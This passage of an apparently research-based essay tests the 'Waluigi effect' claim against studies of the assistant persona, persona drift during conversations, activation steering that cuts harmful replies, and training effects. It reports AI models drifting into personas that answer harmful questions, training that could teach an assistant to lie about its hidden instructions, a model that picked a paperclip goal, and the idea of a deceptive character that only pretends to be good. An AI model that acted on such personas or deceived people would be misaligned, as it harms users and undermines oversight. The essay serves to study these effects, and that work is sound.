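Even when Waluigi gains weight, the model's behaviour hardly changes, because the theorem assumes that it won't. Another result in the paper gives the approximate change in the probability of any set A of bad outputs. It follows that this change can be no larger than about

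ε × √(P(A) × (1 − P(A)))

where ε is the limit on how far the model may move. If 1 percent of outputs are hostile and ε is 0.05, the hostile share can rise by at most about half a percentage point. Nardo's claim is that the villain becomes easier to elicit, so it needs a further step: a later prompt would have to find it easier to raise Waluigi's weight again. Lee and colleagues do not prove this.

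They do prove that, for the same small overall change, training can reduce bad outputs more if it first brings out the hostile component and then suppresses it than if it only strengthens Luigi. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a similar practical technique, in which asking for an unwanted trait during training can keep the trait from appearing later. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained a model on Spanish answers in capital letters and could make it learn only the Spanish or only the capitals.

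Marks and colleagues compare the technique to a school play. Praising a child for playing a bully teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying teaches bullying. Similarly, a model that learns to write insecure code because the user asked for it doesn't become malicious in general. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a chat model to write better villains. But it doesn't confirm the theorem, because the technique works by changing what the training examples imply about the assistant, and nothing in the theorem corresponds to that.

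### What lies opposite the assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked inside three open chat models to see how the assistant persona relates to other characters. They had each model answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a demon, and recorded the average activations for each character. They also recorded the model answering as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

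axis = (activations as the assistant) − (average activations over all fully played characters)

Lu and colleagues mostly found figures such as bards, hermits and ghosts at the other end of this axis from the assistant. We might expect to find villains there if assistant training created a villain as the assistant's mirror image. When the researchers pushed Llama and Gemma far from the assistant, the models wrote in a mystical, theatrical style. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant.

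This is weaker evidence against a mirror image than it looks, because the method subtracts an average over all the characters. Heroes and villains partly cancel out in that average, which leaves a typical fictional character at the far end of the axis. But Lu and colleagues also computed the direction along which the characters differ most, without using the assistant. That direction was similar to the axis, and the assistant was very close to one end of it. So the main difference between characters in these models seems to be how much they resemble an assistant, not whether they are good or evil, though good and evil may still have a direction of their own.

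The traits least like the default assistant are closer to what Nardo described. In Llama, these traits were edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic and flippant. They describe Sydney or Waluigi fairly well, but not a murderer.

Lu and colleagues also tracked how models moved along the axis during conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed close to the assistant when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted much further away when it was emotional troubles or the nature of AI. This difference suggests that conversation length alone did not cause the drift.

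The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far it had just moved. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. This is hard to reconcile with a persona that flips once and stays flipped. However, they did not test the previous position as an alternative predictor, and a user who is in distress on one turn is usually still in distress on the next. The conversations were also too short to detect rare flips.

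Models that had just played a character far from the assistant were more likely to answer a harmful question afterwards, with moderate correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Models that stayed near the assistant very rarely gave harmful answers. The character itself also mattered, since playing the demon led to more harmful answers than playing the angel. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest that leaving the assistant persona makes harmful characters possible but not inevitable.

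They also tried to hold models within the assistant's usual range. For activations h, an axis direction v and a minimum value τ, they replaced h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along the axis. The formula changes nothing while the model is above the minimum, and lifts it back to the minimum when it falls below. With suitable settings, this cut harmful responses to adversarial prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering performance on the benchmarks they tried. Much of the danger in those tests therefore came from personas that could be told apart from the assistant. A villain that looked exactly like the assistant until it acted would have escaped the correction, but the prompts were not designed to find one.

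### When training toward a trait should backfire

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues keeps Nardo's idea that training text supplies the characters a model can play, but explains more clearly when an opposite character should appear. On this account, each training example makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. When training on bad advice makes a model malicious, for instance, it pushes the model toward the trait in the examples rather than away from it.

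Some kinds of good behaviour may still backfire. If developers train an assistant to say it doesn't know its hidden instructions when it does, the assistant may become more likely to lie, because a character who says this is lying. Training it to deny having emotions might likewise teach the model that the assistant has feelings and conceals them. These cases resemble Nardo's Bob and his suspicious speeches against croissants. Explaining a tax form well is much weaker evidence of a hidden opposite.

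Fiction does seem to influence what a bad assistant looks like. When researchers supplied the idea that Claude Opus 4 had a secret goal, the model chose making paperclips, a familiar aim of runaway AIs in stories. Marks and colleagues doubt that anything in Claude's later training would have rewarded that goal. But they also describe work by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of AI systems to the pretraining text. Descriptions of well-behaved AIs made the resulting assistant behave better, and descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse. If good examples mainly strengthened their opposites, the descriptions of well-behaved AIs should have made the assistant behave worse.

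### Whether the claim fits any outcome

A more basic criticism is that no behaviour could count against the claim. A hostile reply can be taken as the waluigi appearing, and a polite one as the waluigi still pretending. One reader of the essay reported that, in an informal trial, ChatGPT gave a single bad answer and then behaved well again, which seemed to contradict the claim that flips are permanent. When asked how they knew this was the sincere character and not a deceptive waluigi, the reader had no strong reason to offer.

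Nardo also allowed for further layers, such as a good character pretending to be a bad one, but guessed that a model gives them little weight. Lee and colleagues prove that any model of their kind can be split into any number of different components, so a researcher who wants to find a Waluigi has a great deal of freedom in choosing components. Nardo recognised a similar problem in the essay's theory. In a reply to readers, Nardo wrote that because a model can be divided into characters in more than one way, the theory risks being "ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial", and promised possible solutions.

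The meaning of "opposite" is also unclear. *thoughts on the waluigi effect* lists a Satanist, an atheist, a nihilist and a scientist as possible opposites of a Christian preacher, and recommends replacing Nardo's "exact opposite" with an intuitive one. The wiki entry *waluigi effect* defines the effect even more loosely, as how easily prompts can switch a model to an opposite personality, and doesn't say that training causes it. A base model that will play any character would therefore fully meet the definition.

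The criticism is fair for these loose versions, but the original claim can be tested. Even within Nardo's theory, a long run of polite answers is evidence for a sincere character over a pretender who sometimes slips. A pretender who never slips under any conditions would behave just like a sincere character, so assuming one doesn't change the expected behaviour. Researchers can also compare a model before and after training to see whether the opposite trait has become easier to elicit.

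Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, developed a suitable measure for a different purpose. They asked models to choose between answers A and B while playing people who differed in one attribute, such as tolerance for risk. The effect of the attribute is the change in

log P(A) − log P(B)

when the attribute changes and everything else stays the same. They compared these effects before and after training in seven pairs of small open models, using 57 attributes.

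After training, the average effect was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its earlier size, depending on the pair. In OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but it weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task. The effects generally kept their direction. Training can therefore make a model respond more strongly to descriptions of many kinds of people, so a nurse or a cautious investor would become easier to request, as would a villain. Some of what looks like a Waluigi effect may be this general improvement in following instructions, and one of Nardo's early critics also warned against confusing the two.

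Zhou and colleagues did not compare good characters with evil ones. Such a comparison would support Nardo only if it showed that training a model to be kind strengthens its response to "you are cruel" more than its response to descriptions unrelated to kindness. If all the responses grew equally, the model would just have become better at playing any character described to it.
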